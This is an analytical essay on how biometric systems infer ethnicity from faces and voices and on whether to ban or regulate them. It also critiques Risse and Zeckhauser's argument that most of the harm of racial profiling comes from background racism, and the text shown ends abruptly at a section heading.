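# Whether to ban or regulate biometric systems that infer ethnicity, and what Risse and Zeckhauser's defence of profiling implies

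## How systems infer ethnicity, and what it means to ban or regulate them

Ethnic inference systems automatically assign people a race or ethnicity by analysing bodily data, such as a photograph of the face or a recording of the voice. Vendors have offered this software to shops and advertisers since at least 2020, and surveillance companies have advertised it. Researchers use it to check whether other AI systems treat groups differently. Lawmakers have to decide whether to ban the practice or allow it with conditions.

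The philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser defined racial profiling in 2004 as police-initiated action that relies on race, ethnicity or national origin and not merely on behaviour. They argued that most of the harm of profiling comes from background injustice, meaning the racism and racial disadvantage that already exist in a society, and that profiling itself adds little. If they are right, the sensible course is to reduce that injustice and regulate profiling, and a ban looks like a mistake. But they were writing about police officers, and their argument may not apply to software that labels every face in view. Whether it applies depends on what the software does.

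### Identifying people and sorting them

Biometric systems perform several tasks that public debate tends to conflate. Verification checks a single claim, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with the face its owner enrolled. Identification searches a whole database for a match, as when police run a camera image against a watchlist. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes both from classification, which attaches a demographic or other label to the sample. The usual legal term for this is biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their bodily data. Ethnic inference is one kind. Estimating a customer's age at a supermarket till is another, which the Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* (2022) uses to show that a system can categorise people without identifying them.

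Products often combine these jobs. According to written testimony published by the House Oversight Democrats, vendors sell facial analysis as an add-on to facial recognition, and developers train many of these systems on the same datasets. The Tony Blair Institute points out that legal definitions of biometric data based on unique identification, such as the one in the EU's data protection regulation, fit categorisation badly.

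### From a face to a label

The first step is detection, in which a program draws a rectangle around each face or person in a picture. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) did this for a public collection of some 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train image models, and got 276 million rectangles. It discarded any with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer matched human ones reliably below that size. Almost 200 million remained. Face systems usually straighten the cropped face as well. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) rotated and rescaled every face so that the eyes were level and in the same place in a 256-by-256-pixel image.

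A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The base version of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, produces a list of 768. Training gives similar images similar lists. In general, no single number represents skin colour or anything else a person could name, but together the numbers carry a lot of information about appearance.

The last step is a classifier trained on images already labelled by ethnicity. In the simplest design, it calculates a raw score for each category by multiplying the numbers in the embedding by that category's weights and adding the products. It then exponentiates the raw scores and divides each result by the total of the results, so that the final scores sum to one. Raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The system returns the top category and its score, and an operator can discard answers that score below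 a chosen threshold. Girrbach and colleagues found that applying a threshold raised the share of people labelled White.

A score of 0.66 means that the picture resembles the training pictures with that label more than it resembles those with the other labels. It can be read as a 66% chance that the person belongs to the group only if somebody has checked the scores against known cases. The system assigns one of its labels even to a face from a group that isn't on its list.

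Building a system that infers ethnicity takes very little specialist work. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) took embeddings from general-purpose models, without retraining them, and trained simple classifiers to infer ethnicity using ten photographs each of 400 people. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) classified images without having to train a classifier or collect labelled faces. It sent each image to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a short instruction to pick exactly one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

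Voice systems work the same way. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, turned each recording of a celebrity into 192 numbers and trained a small network to choose among 29 accents. The network was right 64% of the time from one utterance and 75% when they averaged over all of a speaker's recordings, compared with 39% for weighted guessing. *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings* (2026) reports an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.66 across 13 accents for speakers the system had not heard before. These results bear only indirectly on ethnicity. Rahman and colleagues used nationality as a stand-in for accent, and accent is itself a weak guide to descent, since a Londoner of Bengali parentage may sound like any other Londoner.

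Germany already uses a related system at scale, which Juliane Beck describes in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). An asylum applicant without reliable papers describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes, and the software returns percentages for different dialects, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. The migration office puts the recognition rate at up to 85%, but linguists doubt that figure. The software estimates region of origin rather than ethnicity itself, though the same technique would work for either.

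### Who picks the categories

Someone has to choose the categories and label every training image with one of them. Khan and Fu found that computer vision researchers had come to use a common list (White, Black, East Asian, South Asian), based partly on the US census and partly on which groups the researchers thought looked distinct. Girrbach and colleagues used seven categories, including Hispanic and Middle Eastern. They concede that this scheme mixes race and ethnicity inconsistently, but they kept it to match earlier work.

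The labels mostly come from strangers looking at photographs. For the faces that Sony and colleagues used, three annotators of different ethnic backgrounds had voted on each person's label. Girrbach and colleagues used AI models instead, keeping an image for training only if three separate models gave it the same label and its caption contained a matching keyword, such as the name of a country. Both methods record what *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) calls observed race. This is distinct from the box a person ticks on a form, how they privately identify, how they believe others see them, and physical traits such as skin colour, and any of these can differ from the others.

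Asking people their ethnicity gives a better label for many purposes, but the label is still a social one. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian collection of politicians' faces, takes race and colour from the politicians' own official declarations, and warns that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what they declare.

According to Drozdowski and colleagues, a draft report by the international standards organisation ISO defined ethnicity as belonging to a group with a common origin, customs or traditions, none of which a camera can photograph. Appearance still correlates loosely with ethnic and racial categories, because ancestry correlates with geography and because people drew racial lines partly around visible traits. Some people in northeast India, for example, look East Asian to most observers but are South Asian in the literal sense. Someone considered Black in the United States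 may not be considered Black in Brazil. A classifier learns how one society categorised people at one time and applies those categories wherever the customer installs it.

### How far the labels agree

In 2021, Khan and Fu measured how much labelling rules differ between datasets. They took four datasets that researchers were using to test face software for fairness, all with nominally the same four categories, and trained a separate classifier on each. They reasoned that a classifier learns the labelling rules of whoever made its dataset, so comparing the classifiers amounts to comparing the rules.

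Each classifier matched the existing labels for 81% to 93% of the faces held back from training in its own dataset. On the other three datasets, the average fell to between 72% and 81%. Fleiss' kappa measures how much the four classifiers agreed with one another beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. It averaged 0.78 for faces in the Black category, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White.

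Conflicting rules seem to be the main cause of the disagreement between classifiers, and small datasets a lesser one. Khan and Fu cut each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on every third. For all but one dataset, these classifiers agreed with each other more than the four trained on full datasets had, despite seeing far fewer faces. Some people also got conflicting labels in photograph after photograph, while others almost never did, so a person with an ambiguous face cannot count on the errors evening out.

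A last experiment used small hand-picked sets of faces from eight ethnic groups. Agreement (kappa) was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for Balochi people. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes, and that the high agreement on Black faces reflects a narrow selection of who counts as Black. The Balochi figure is based on 27 faces, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

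That work is old by this field's standards, but newer measurements still show the problem, and much of it comes from the human labellers. Girrbach and colleagues compared their classifier's labels for 648 images with those of two people. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa for two raters, was 0.638 between person and machine and 0.654 between the two people. Mucher and colleagues used 300 images of AI-generated faces, for which there were no correct answers, and got 0.786 between two people and 0.715 between people and Gemini. Agreement with Gemini was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category, where the two people also disagreed a good deal. Both results suggest that current systems label faces roughly as another human observer would, but they don't show how well those labels match what people would say about themselves.

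Smaller general-purpose models do considerably worse. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested open models, mostly of seven or eight billion parameters, on about 2,000 faces spread evenly over seven groups. The best model was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. One model, on tightly cropped faces, got none of the Latino or Southeast Asian ones right. Another labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. A related model, trained the same way but built on a different language model, tended to label such faces as Indian or White instead, so ambiguous labels cannot be the whole explanation. Looser crops improved accuracy, by 10 and 14 percentage points in two cases, so those models were evidently using the background as well as the face.

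The published figures for commercial systems are patchy. *MMDT* (2025) asked GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, for the ethnicity of 29 people from selfies and identity photographs, and the model was right 82.8% of the time. Anthropic's Claude refused every request. These models are far from the strongest of 2026.

### What an accuracy figure hides

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that a widely used face classifier is about 90% accurate on real faces, using four categories. Sony and colleagues report 95.8% for their best combination, also using four. Their figure is less impressive than it looks because 76% of the people in their dataset are labelled "Caucasian Latin", so a program that gave that label to every face would score 76%. Several of the combinations they tested scored exactly 76%.

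Two other measures expose this sort of thing. For a given group, sensitivity is the share of its members whom the system correctly labels as members:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Specificity is the share of non-members whom the system correctly leaves out:

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

The program that always answers "Caucasian Latin" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero for that group. For each of the other three groups, its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%. Raising the threshold for a label generally lowers sensitivity and increases specificity, so choosing a threshold requires deciding whether it is worse to miss members of a group or to label other people as members.

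Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine how often a flag is correct, because that also depends on the group's share of the population. In an invented example, a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity looks for a group that makes up 2% of a city. Among 100,000 passers-by, it correctly flags 1,800 of the 2,000 members and wrongly flags 4,900 of the 98,000 others, so roughly three flags in four are wrong. These calculations also assume that each person's true ethnicity is known, but the label treated as true is usually another observer's opinion.

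### What people use it for

Security uses attract the most attention, and the best known is Uyghur recognition in China. NtechLab, a Moscow company whose face recognition runs on the city's 170,000 cameras, also announced a feature to recognise ethnicity, as The Outline's *A new ‘ethnicity recognition’ tool is just automated racial profiling* reported. The company said such classifiers could be used in retail and healthcare, and to narrow a database search. Police who narrowed a search this way would compare a suspect's image only with records of people who carry the same label, so a wrong label would exclude the person they were looking for.

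In 2020 the Wall Street Journal counted more than a dozen companies that marketed race classification. *Race Recognition*, a summary of that report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names several of them. Face++ offered it for tracking consumers and targeting advertisements. Spectrico said that billboard companies used its software to learn who looked at their advertisements, and that dating apps used it to check how users had labelled themselves. Cognitec sold the function but said that none of its customers had used it, and Facewatch, which looks for suspected shoplifters, had stopped recording race. No comparable count seems to have appeared since. A new one would understate how available race classification is, because anyone with access to a general-purpose model that answers questions about a person's race doesn't need a specialist vendor.

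Researchers apply the same technique to collections of images. Girrbach and colleagues labelled their 200 million crops to find out what image models learn from, and found that people who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related text more often than expected. Mucher and colleagues labelled the output of three image generators and found that all three produced too few Black faces compared with census figures. Such studies are bias audits, which check whether a system or institution treats demographic groups differently. They use the same software as the billboard company for nearly the opposite purpose, and any rule on ethnic inference has to deal with both uses.

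### Prohibition and conditional permission

A ban forbids a whole category of practice without weighing each use. Conditional permission allows the practice where it meets stated tests of purpose, necessity, safeguards or oversight. Lawmakers can apply either rule to building, selling or using a system, and the stage they choose matters nearly as much as the rule.

Building is the hardest stage to police. A ban at this stage would forbid people to train ethnic classifiers, and perhaps to assemble the labelled faces. It would stop dedicated products, along with the datasets that auditors rely on. It would do little about general-purpose models, whose embeddings carry ethnic information even though nobody intended them to. A permit system could instead let researchers build classifiers for stated purposes and restrict who gets them. Girrbach and colleagues consider a similar restriction voluntarily,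 releasing their labels and model only on request to people who acknowledge the ethical limits.

Rules on selling apply to fewer parties, and those parties are more visible. A legislature could make vendors remove the function that infers ethnicity, as Facewatch did voluntarily, or require general-purpose models to refuse to infer it, as Claude did in the tests for *MMDT*. If the law allowed sales on conditions, vendors might be able to sell only to approved buyers, or only after publishing sensitivity and specificity for each group. Most of these rules would not reach software that people can download and run themselves.

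Rules on use can treat a police force differently from an auditor. Germany's dialect software illustrates how conditions on use work in practice, although it infers region, not ethnicity. A statute authorises the software, officials may use it only when an applicant's papers are missing or suspect, and a person makes the decision. But such conditions can fail. Verfassungsblog reports that the migration office cannot say precisely how much weight the software's result carries in the final decision, which leaves an applicant little to contest. A ban on use avoids this problem because an inspector only has to establish that the system was used. However, it also covers harmless and helpful uses unless the drafters write exceptions, and each exception brings back some of the weighing that the ban was supposed to avoid.

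The Tony Blair Institute favours governing these technologies over banning them outright, arguing that a ban would also block beneficial innovation. Its examples include age checks, drowsiness alarms in cars and detecting pain in patients who cannot speak. None of these involves ethnicity, so the case for permitting ethnic inference needs other support.

Part of the disagreement is ethical, and no measurement will settle it. Consequentialists judge a practice by comparing its total benefits and harms for everyone affected with those of the alternatives. On this view, ethnic inference is acceptable wherever it does more good than any available substitute, and a ban is justified only if it removes more harm than benefit.

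Nonconsequentialists hold that some acts wrong people regardless of their overall consequences, because they violate a right, distribute a burden unfairly or express contempt. On this view, sorting people by ethnicity could be wrong even if it catches more offenders, but permissible in an audit that treats nobody worse.

Risse and Zeckhauser's claim matters to both approaches, because each depends on what the practice itself does to people. If a shop's camera labels a man as belonging to a minority and a guard then follows him, much of his humiliation plausibly comes from what had already happened to him and to people like him. Switching off the camera would not change that history, and the guard would very likely still be there. If the harm lies in background injustice, a ban may be aimed at the wrong target.

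## Risse and Zeckhauser's claim that most of the harm comes from background racism

In *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser wrote mainly about American police who stop and search Black drivers and pedestrians. They did not set out to defend every kind of profiling. They think neither unqualified support nor unqualified opposition is defensible, and that the right answer may differ between neighbourhoods. They claim that even in a racist society the police can sometimes do more good than harm by taking race into account, because profiling itself causes much less of the harm than its critics suppose.

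### What they defend and what they set aside

Risse and Zeckhauser define racial profiling as action that relies on race "and not merely" on behaviour, which is broader than it may look. An earlier definition, from a report that the US Justice Department supported, covered action that relies on race "rather than" behaviour, so it would have excluded an officer who considered both. Risse and Zeckhauser wanted to include a police force that stops 40% of Black drivers who exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour but only 20% of white drivers who do the same. They are also much more interested in policy than in what an individual officer believes.

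The definition covers looking for a particular suspect, screening airline passengers, and searching cars and pedestrians for drugs or guns. Risse and Zeckhauser concentrate on the car and pedestrian searches because they consider these the hardest to justify. No specific crime has prompted the search, and a driver cannot plan for it as a passenger plans for airport security. They reason that if profiling is defensible on the highway, it is defensible at the airport too.

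Risse and Zeckhauser assume that membership of certain racial groups correlates significantly with committing certain crimes. They also assume that police who stop, search or investigate more members of those groups eliminate more crime than they could by any other measure of equal cost and disruption. If either assumption is false, they say, the moral question doesn't arise, because profiling would be plainly illegitimate.

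Even if race correlates with crime, profiling may not improve crime control. Searches may prevent little crime, or other facts about a person may provide most of the information that race seems to provide. Risse and Zeckhauser cite a newspaper report from Massachusetts, where officers were far more likely to search the cars of Black and Hispanic drivers they had pulled over, yet white drivers were more likely to face drug charges after a search. If white drivers were more likely to carry drugs, profiling should have targeted them. In the 2003 working-paper version, *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser remarked that their assumptions may well fail. Profiling also affects the crime figures. Mogensen points out in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* that police who profile a group will arrest more of its members, and that citing those arrests as a reason to keep profiling would be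 circular.

Risse and Zeckhauser then separate the use of race from two other things that people often have in mind when they object to profiling. The first is police abuse. In 1992 Robert Wilkins, a public defender, was driving home from a funeral with relatives when Maryland police stopped them for doing 60 in a 55 zone. The family had to stand in the rain while officers and dogs searched their rented Cadillac and found nothing. Risse and Zeckhauser condemn this treatment but regard abuse as a separate problem with its own remedies, such as training, video recording and stiff punishment. They reason that abuse would persist without profiling, and that profiling without abuse would still reduce crime and still need a justification.

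The other is disproportionate screening, by which they mean searching members of a group more often than helps the investigation. On their assumptions, some imbalance helps. If 10% of a group and 5% of the whole population break a law, police who search only that group catch twice as many offenders per search as police who search at random. But searching nobody else would give everyone else a "free crime", so an efficient force searches all groups at different rates. They consider anything beyond the efficient rate illegitimate. They add that a force must profile even-handedly, and not only where profiling happens to target minorities.

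Risse and Zeckhauser consider only the use of race as information by officers who behave properly and search no more than they need to. Other philosophers have adopted a similar restriction, and Mogensen calls such profiling "unalloyed" racial profiling. The restriction makes the question clearer, but it also means that Risse and Zeckhauser leave out the worst things that happen at roadsides when they weigh the harms and benefits.

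### The utilitarian argument

Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on people's welfare, so most people expect them to favour profiling if it reduces crime. Risse and Zeckhauser were answering Randall Kennedy, a Harvard law professor who thought otherwise. In *Suspect Policy* (The New Republic, 1999), Kennedy accepted that young Black men commit a disproportionate share of street crime in the United States, and he denied that officers who profile must be bigots. But he thought the defenders of profiling had left out a major harm, the resentment it breeds among Black people of every social class.

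That resentment also hampers the police. Kennedy describes witnesses who won't cooperate and jurors who want to get even with the system. Encounters can get worse over time, because the same people are stopped repeatedly and the same officers keep meeting angry drivers. Drivers show their resentment, officers respond in kind, and eventually someone gets hurt. Kennedy would rather spend more on other kinds of policing and spread the cost across everyone.

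Risse and Zeckhauser accept that these costs count, but think that Kennedy has misjudged how many of them are due to profiling. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Profiling reduces crime by more than other measures of equal cost and disruption.
2. Its main harms are resentment, a sense of hurt, and lost trust in the police.
3. Those harms are largely expressive, meaning that they occur mainly because of harm attached to other practices, in this case background injustice.
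4. A utilitarian should count against profiling only its incremental harm, which is what it adds when everything else in society stays the same.
5. The incremental harm is modest.
6. Profiling is therefore justified, on utilitarian grounds, wherever the reduction in crime outweighs the incremental harm and no alternative does better.

Risse and Zeckhauser distinguish two kinds of resentment. First, a man may resent that the police treated him as a member of a group and ignored everything else about him. This resentment has nothing to do with racism, so they count it fully against profiling, but they expect a good explanation to remove most of it. They suggest that young drivers will generally put up with higher insurance premiums once they have seen the accident figures.

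He may also resent that the police treated a central part of his identity as suspicious. Risse and Zeckhauser think this kind of resentment matters more, and they trace it to background injustice. How much it hurts depends on how society already regards the characteristic, and on why he thinks the officer really picked him.

### What makes a harm expressive

Risse and Zeckhauser call a harm expressive if it "occurs primarily because of harm attached to other practices or events". The philosopher Annabelle Lever, one of their main critics, accurately calls this a causal thesis (Lever (2007) develops her objections to it). Philosophers often use "expressive" differently, to describe what an act communicates. Mogensen cites Deborah Hellman, who argues that profiling is wrong because it conveys a demeaning message about Black Americans.

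Risse and Zeckhauser give the example of neo-Nazis marching through a neighbourhood where Holocaust survivors live. The march causes expressive harm even if the marchers only walk past in uniform. It would do little harm if the Nazi movement had collapsed into insignificance in the 1920s. Torture, prison sentences and fines are not expressive harms, because they hurt people whatever else goes on in the society.

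Sometimes the act that triggers the harm has no connection with race. For example, a badly organised department store takes 45 minutes to process an application for credit. A white customer probably blames incompetence, but a Black customer who has faced discrimination elsewhere may conclude that the clerk is making her wait because she is Black. She then suffers an additional harm, which stems from the discrimination she has faced outside the shop.

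An event can cause expressive harm by reminding people of something painful, as the march does. It can also become a focal point, a symbol of a whole pattern of mistreatment. Risse and Zeckhauser think profiling is a focal point. They think this helps explain why white Americans often fail to understand the anger about it, since they see only a police stop and not the mistreatment it symbolizes for Black people.

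### The evidence they offer

Risse and Zeckhauser base their case largely on two thought experiments. In one, they imagine a society as close as possible to the United States but without racism. Race has caused no gaps in income or education, and nobody has heard of race-related police abuse. They conjecture that people in this society would not be offended if investigators used race, and would feel no resentment, hurt or loss of trust.

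In the other case, racism continues but profiling stops, perhaps because the Supreme Court has outlawed it and the police obey. Risse and Zeckhauser conjecture that resentment, hurt and distrust among minorities would not fall significantly, because the racism would remain, along with the attitudes that lead to police abuse and to discrimination in other parts of life.

They also point to real cases where the authorities single people out and cause little offence. Men between 15 and 40 commit a disproportionate share of violent crime, and hardly anyone objects when security staff check them more often than elderly women. During the hunt for the Washington sniper in 2002, investigators concentrated on white men because most earlier serial killers had been white, and Risse and Zeckhauser report no objection from white people. The snipers turned out to be two Black men, who apparently got through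 roadblocks with incriminating evidence in their car. Security officers at Israel's Ben Gurion Airport pay more attention to departing tourists who have spent time in Arab areas. Risse and Zeckhauser restrict this example to tourists because including Arabs would assume what they are trying to prove.

Tourists, white Americans and men in general are not already held in contempt for the characteristic being profiled, so these cases resemble the imagined society without racism. They suggest that profiling does little harm to people whom society otherwise treats well, but they don't show how much better off a mistreated group would be if profiling stopped.

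Even the suggestion that profiling is fairly harmless without a hostile background is disputable. Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, imagines a society in which platinum blondes have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease. Williams argues that doctors and health officials would not be justified in profiling them. Platinum blondes are not an oppressed group, so if Williams is right, some objections to profiling don't depend on background injustice.

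Risse and Zeckhauser use these points to assess the incremental harm of profiling. They ask the reader to imagine that profiling ends but racism and racial disparities stay exactly as they are, and to estimate how much better off African Americans would be. They answer "only slightly so".

### How far they think the argument reaches

Risse and Zeckhauser cannot see how anyone would provide conclusive evidence for that estimate or for its opposite, and they acknowledge that this leaves an "empirical gap" in their argument. They also find it hard to compare gains in safety with injured feelings, or to judge how many real cases would pass the test.

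As a rough guide, Risse and Zeckhauser think it might support searches for contraband in certain neighbourhoods. They doubt that it would support drug searches on the New Jersey Turnpike, then the best-known site of American profiling, because stopping cars on a major highway seems unlikely to reduce the drug trade much. They are unsure of the facts here too, and cite in a footnote a press report that federal drug officials had held up New Jersey's troopers as models for other states.

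Risse and Zeckhauser also don't assume that everyone in a group suffers alike. State troopers pulled over Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist who commuted to an office near Newark in a gold BMW, more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000. A successful man like him may take a stop as a sign that none of his achievements have raised his standing, while a poorer man may take it as one more of the day's humiliations. Risse and Zeckhauser say that either of them might have the greater complaint. They also require profiling to meet conditions of fairness, so it is not enough for them that its benefits outweigh its harms.

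### An invented example

The weak point in the argument is the move from "largely expressive" to "modest". A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose it were possible to measure the total harm that a minority suffers from racism and profiling, and that the results were as follows:

| | No profiling | Profiling |
|---|---|---|
| **No racism** | 0 | 5 |
| **Racism** | 60 | 100 |

The society in the bottom right-hand corner has both racism and profiling, and its minority suffers 100 units of harm. If racism disappeared and profiling continued, the harm would fall by 95 units to 5. If profiling stopped and racism continued, it would fall by 40 units to 60.

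The two savings add up to 135, which is more than the total harm, because both include the same 35 units. Those units arise only when profiling and racism are both present, so removing either one gets rid of them. Profiling alone accounts for 5 units and racism alone for 60.

Epidemiologists also find that when a disease has several interacting causes, the shares they attribute to each can add up to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* explains. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes the use of such shares to summarise what is known about a disease. Somebody who says that the major known risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer may only be summarising in this way, rather than predicting what would happen if one of those factors were removed.

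A legislator deciding whether to stop profiling needs the prediction. Parfit (1984) makes the corresponding point about ethics in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*. He rejects the "share-of-the-total" view, which assigns each participant a fixed portion of a joint benefit or harm, and holds that we should look at the difference an act makes compared with the alternatives.

In the example, profiling adds 40 units of harm. Without racism, 35 of those units would not exist, so seven-eighths of the added harm is expressive by Risse and Zeckhauser's definition. Stopping profiling would still spare the minority all 40 units, so a harm can be large even when it is almost entirely expressive.

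If racism alone caused 90 units of harm instead of 60, and the rest of the table stayed the same, removing racism would still prevent 95 units, but removing profiling would prevent only 10. In both cases, profiling would cause 5 units of harm in a society without racism. Imagining that society therefore shows that the harm depends on racism, but not whether profiling adds 10 units or 40 when racism is present. Finding that out requires imagining a ban in a society that remains racist.

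The distinction could change the decision. Suppose profiling prevents crime that would have caused 20 units of harm. It does more good than harm in the version where it adds 10 units of harm, but leaves people 20 units worse off in the version where it adds 40. A policymaker who looked only at the 5 units would approve it in both versions.

Risse and Zeckhauser's own example of the neo-Nazi march has this structure. The survivors' distress at the march depends almost wholly on what the Nazis did decades earlier. Yet they would escape nearly all of that distress if the marchers stayed at home, so it makes sense to want the march called off even though this wouldn't change the history.

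Risse and Zeckhauser show some awareness of the difference, since they define incremental harm correctly and imagine a ban. Course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racial Profiling* (2014) accordingly list as separate theses that the harms are expressive and that the increment is small. But Risse and Zeckhauser also infer the second from the first. They write that the incremental harm will be small if most of the apparent harm of profiling has underlying causes, and that their case for expressive harm "provides by itself some basis" for thinking so. That case provides no such basis, because in the original table 95 of the 100 units vanish without racism, and profiling still adds 40.

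### How much the imagined ban can prove

Without that inference, the argument depends on Risse and Zeckhauser's conjecture that a ban would do little for minorities. They are guessing how millions of people would feel, and they cite no measurements. Two features of the guess make it weaker than it first appears.

Risse and Zeckhauser describe the improvement from ending profiling in relative terms. Resentment would not fall "significantly", and African Americans would be "only slightly" better off. But a small fraction of an enormous harm may still be greater than the benefits of profiling. If background racism causes 90 units of harm and profiling adds 10, a ban removes only a tenth of the total, but that is reason enough to impose it if profiling prevents only 8 units of harm from crime.

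The other concerns what it means to keep everything else the same. Risse and Zeckhauser take no view on whether profiling helps cause police abuse, for instance by leading to stops during which abuse can occur. They can leave this open when defining their subject. But if profiling does lead to more abuse, a ban would reduce abuse, and a utilitarian has to count that reduction as an effect of the policy rather than hold abuse fixed. Kennedy's account of officers and drivers provoking each other describes one way profiling could lead to more abuse.

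### What Risse and Zeckhauser can reply

Risse and Zeckhauser have a good answer to anyone who blames profiling for all 100 units of harm, which is that 60 would remain after a ban. Someone who has just been humiliated by the police may well be reacting to all 100. But Kennedy may not have made this mistake. He wrote in The New Republic that profiling "constantly adds to the sense of resentment", which is a claim about the harm profiling adds. If so, he agrees with Risse and Zeckhauser that this added harm is what to measure, but disagrees with them about how large it is.

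Risse and Zeckhauser could also insist that a realistic table would be closer to the version with 90 in it. Discrimination in schools, housing and employment would outlast any ban on profiling, and they suspect that the harms of racism overlap, so that ending one brings little relief. This may be true of people's overall welfare, but it is harder to believe of trust in the police, which police conduct presumably affects more directly than hiring practices do. They also say that their argument would hold even if profiling were the single most important practice that expresses racism, but in that case it would be rather surprising if ending it changed so little.

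Another objection is that there is no underlying racism apart from practices such as profiling, because racism is just the accumulation of many practices, and profiling is one of the main ones. Kennedy had quoted a Black police officer, Don Jackson, who wrote that the police are the most prominent reminder of a Black American's second-class citizenship. Risse and Zeckhauser reply that this objection changes only the wording, since one can replace "underlying racism" with "the other practices that make up racism" and compare the same two situations. They are right, and the bottom row of the table would be the same under either description. But in this reply they give no reason to think that the gap between the two numbers in that row is small.

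Someone might also worry that any racist practice could be excused as merely expressive. Risse and Zeckhauser answer that profiling, unlike most such practices, benefits society as a whole. So a practice isn't excused just because its harm is expressive. It has to be justified by its benefits, weighed against the increment.

The most awkward case for Risse and Zeckhauser came from a reader of their draft, who brought up Arabs in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The reader argued that prejudice against Arabs already existed but was mostly latent, and that profiling turned it into something close to full-blown social stigma. If the reader is right, profiling added a large increment to a moderate background, as in the table with 60 in it. Risse and Zeckhauser respond that the attacks were so traumatic that it is hard to compare what followed with anything else. This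 is a fair point, since hostility to Arabs would probably have risen without any profiling. But it only makes the case inconclusive, and they have no clearer case to support their own claim.

Risse and Zeckhauser might reply with their argument that searching everyone to avoid searching by race would be expensive, and that the money would be better spent on eradicating racism. The numbers partly support them, since removing racism reduces the harm by 95 and removing profiling reduces it by 40. However, a court can end a police practice with a ruling, while nobody knows how to end racism, however much is spent. As long as racism lasts, the choice is between a harm of 100 with profiling and 60 without it. A government can also stop profiling and work against racism at the same time, and stopping a practice need not use up money that would have gone to schools or housing.

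Lever reports that Risse later explained that discounting expressive harm means giving it less weight than it may seem to warrant, without ignoring it. He also conceded that the 2004 paper might have underestimated the increment. At a symposium in 2006, he agreed that the same discount applies to the benefits of profiling wherever they result from background racism.

Risse and Zeckhauser think it plausible that minority crime is partly a symptom of discrimination. If so, some of the crime that profiling prevents exists only because of racism. If the harms of profiling count for less because racism helped cause them, then so must the benefit of preventing crimes that racism helped cause. It is simpler to discount neither and compare all the harm that profiling adds with all the harm it prevents, which is what their definition of incremental harm requires anyway.

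Evidence could narrow the gap, even without closing it. Suppose one city stopped profiling and a similar city continued. Researchers could survey minority residents of both cities before and after the change, asking about resentment and trust in the police, and compare how the answers changed. The result would hold only for those cities and their police forces, but Risse and Zeckhauser wanted the question settled community by community anyway.

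## The conditions Risse and Zeckhauser set, applied to automated inference

A practice that does more good than harm overall can still wrong the people it targets. Risse and Zeckhauser therefore answer two objections that don't depend on weighing harms against benefits. The first is that profiling is discriminatory, and the second is that it makes minorities bear more than their share of the burden of keeping everyone safe. Their answers hold only under certain conditions, most of which apply equally well to cameras and police officers.

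### Why they deny that profiling is pejorative discrimination

Risse and Zeckhauser use "pejorative discrimination" to mean treating groups differently with the intention or effect of creating or maintaining an oppressive relationship between them. The term also covers keeping a group at a disadvantage by denying its members access to positions or public services. Their examples include segregated facilities and a college that used geographical criteria to limit the number of Jewish students. They don't count affirmative action as pejorative discrimination.

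Risse and Zeckhauser concentrate on oppression, because a police stop doesn't shut anyone out of a job or a service. A force that profiles only to curb crime doesn't intend to oppress anyone, although they acknowledge that policymakers may hide their real motives. On whether profiling has an oppressive effect, they return to their claim that its harm is expressive. Since this harm derives from an oppressive relationship that already exists, they conclude that profiling does not itself contribute to that relationship.

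This conclusion doesn't follow, since a practice can hurt people because of existing oppression and also make that oppression worse. Lever thinks it likely, for instance, that profiling discourages Black people from living, travelling and working in white neighbourhoods, and from joining the police. If so, it deepens segregation. Risse and Zeckhauser can't simply reply that such effects are small, because they say in a footnote that this step of their argument relies on the nature of the harm, not its size.

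The step matters a great deal because Risse and Zeckhauser accept that security could not outweigh pejorative discrimination. A government that discriminates against people does something close to attacking them, but failing to prevent a crime is not an attack on the victim. Many nonconsequentialists hold that the duty not to attack innocent people limits what anyone may do to achieve a good result. On that view, if profiling is pejorative discrimination, its success against crime cannot justify it.

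### When a group may have to carry more

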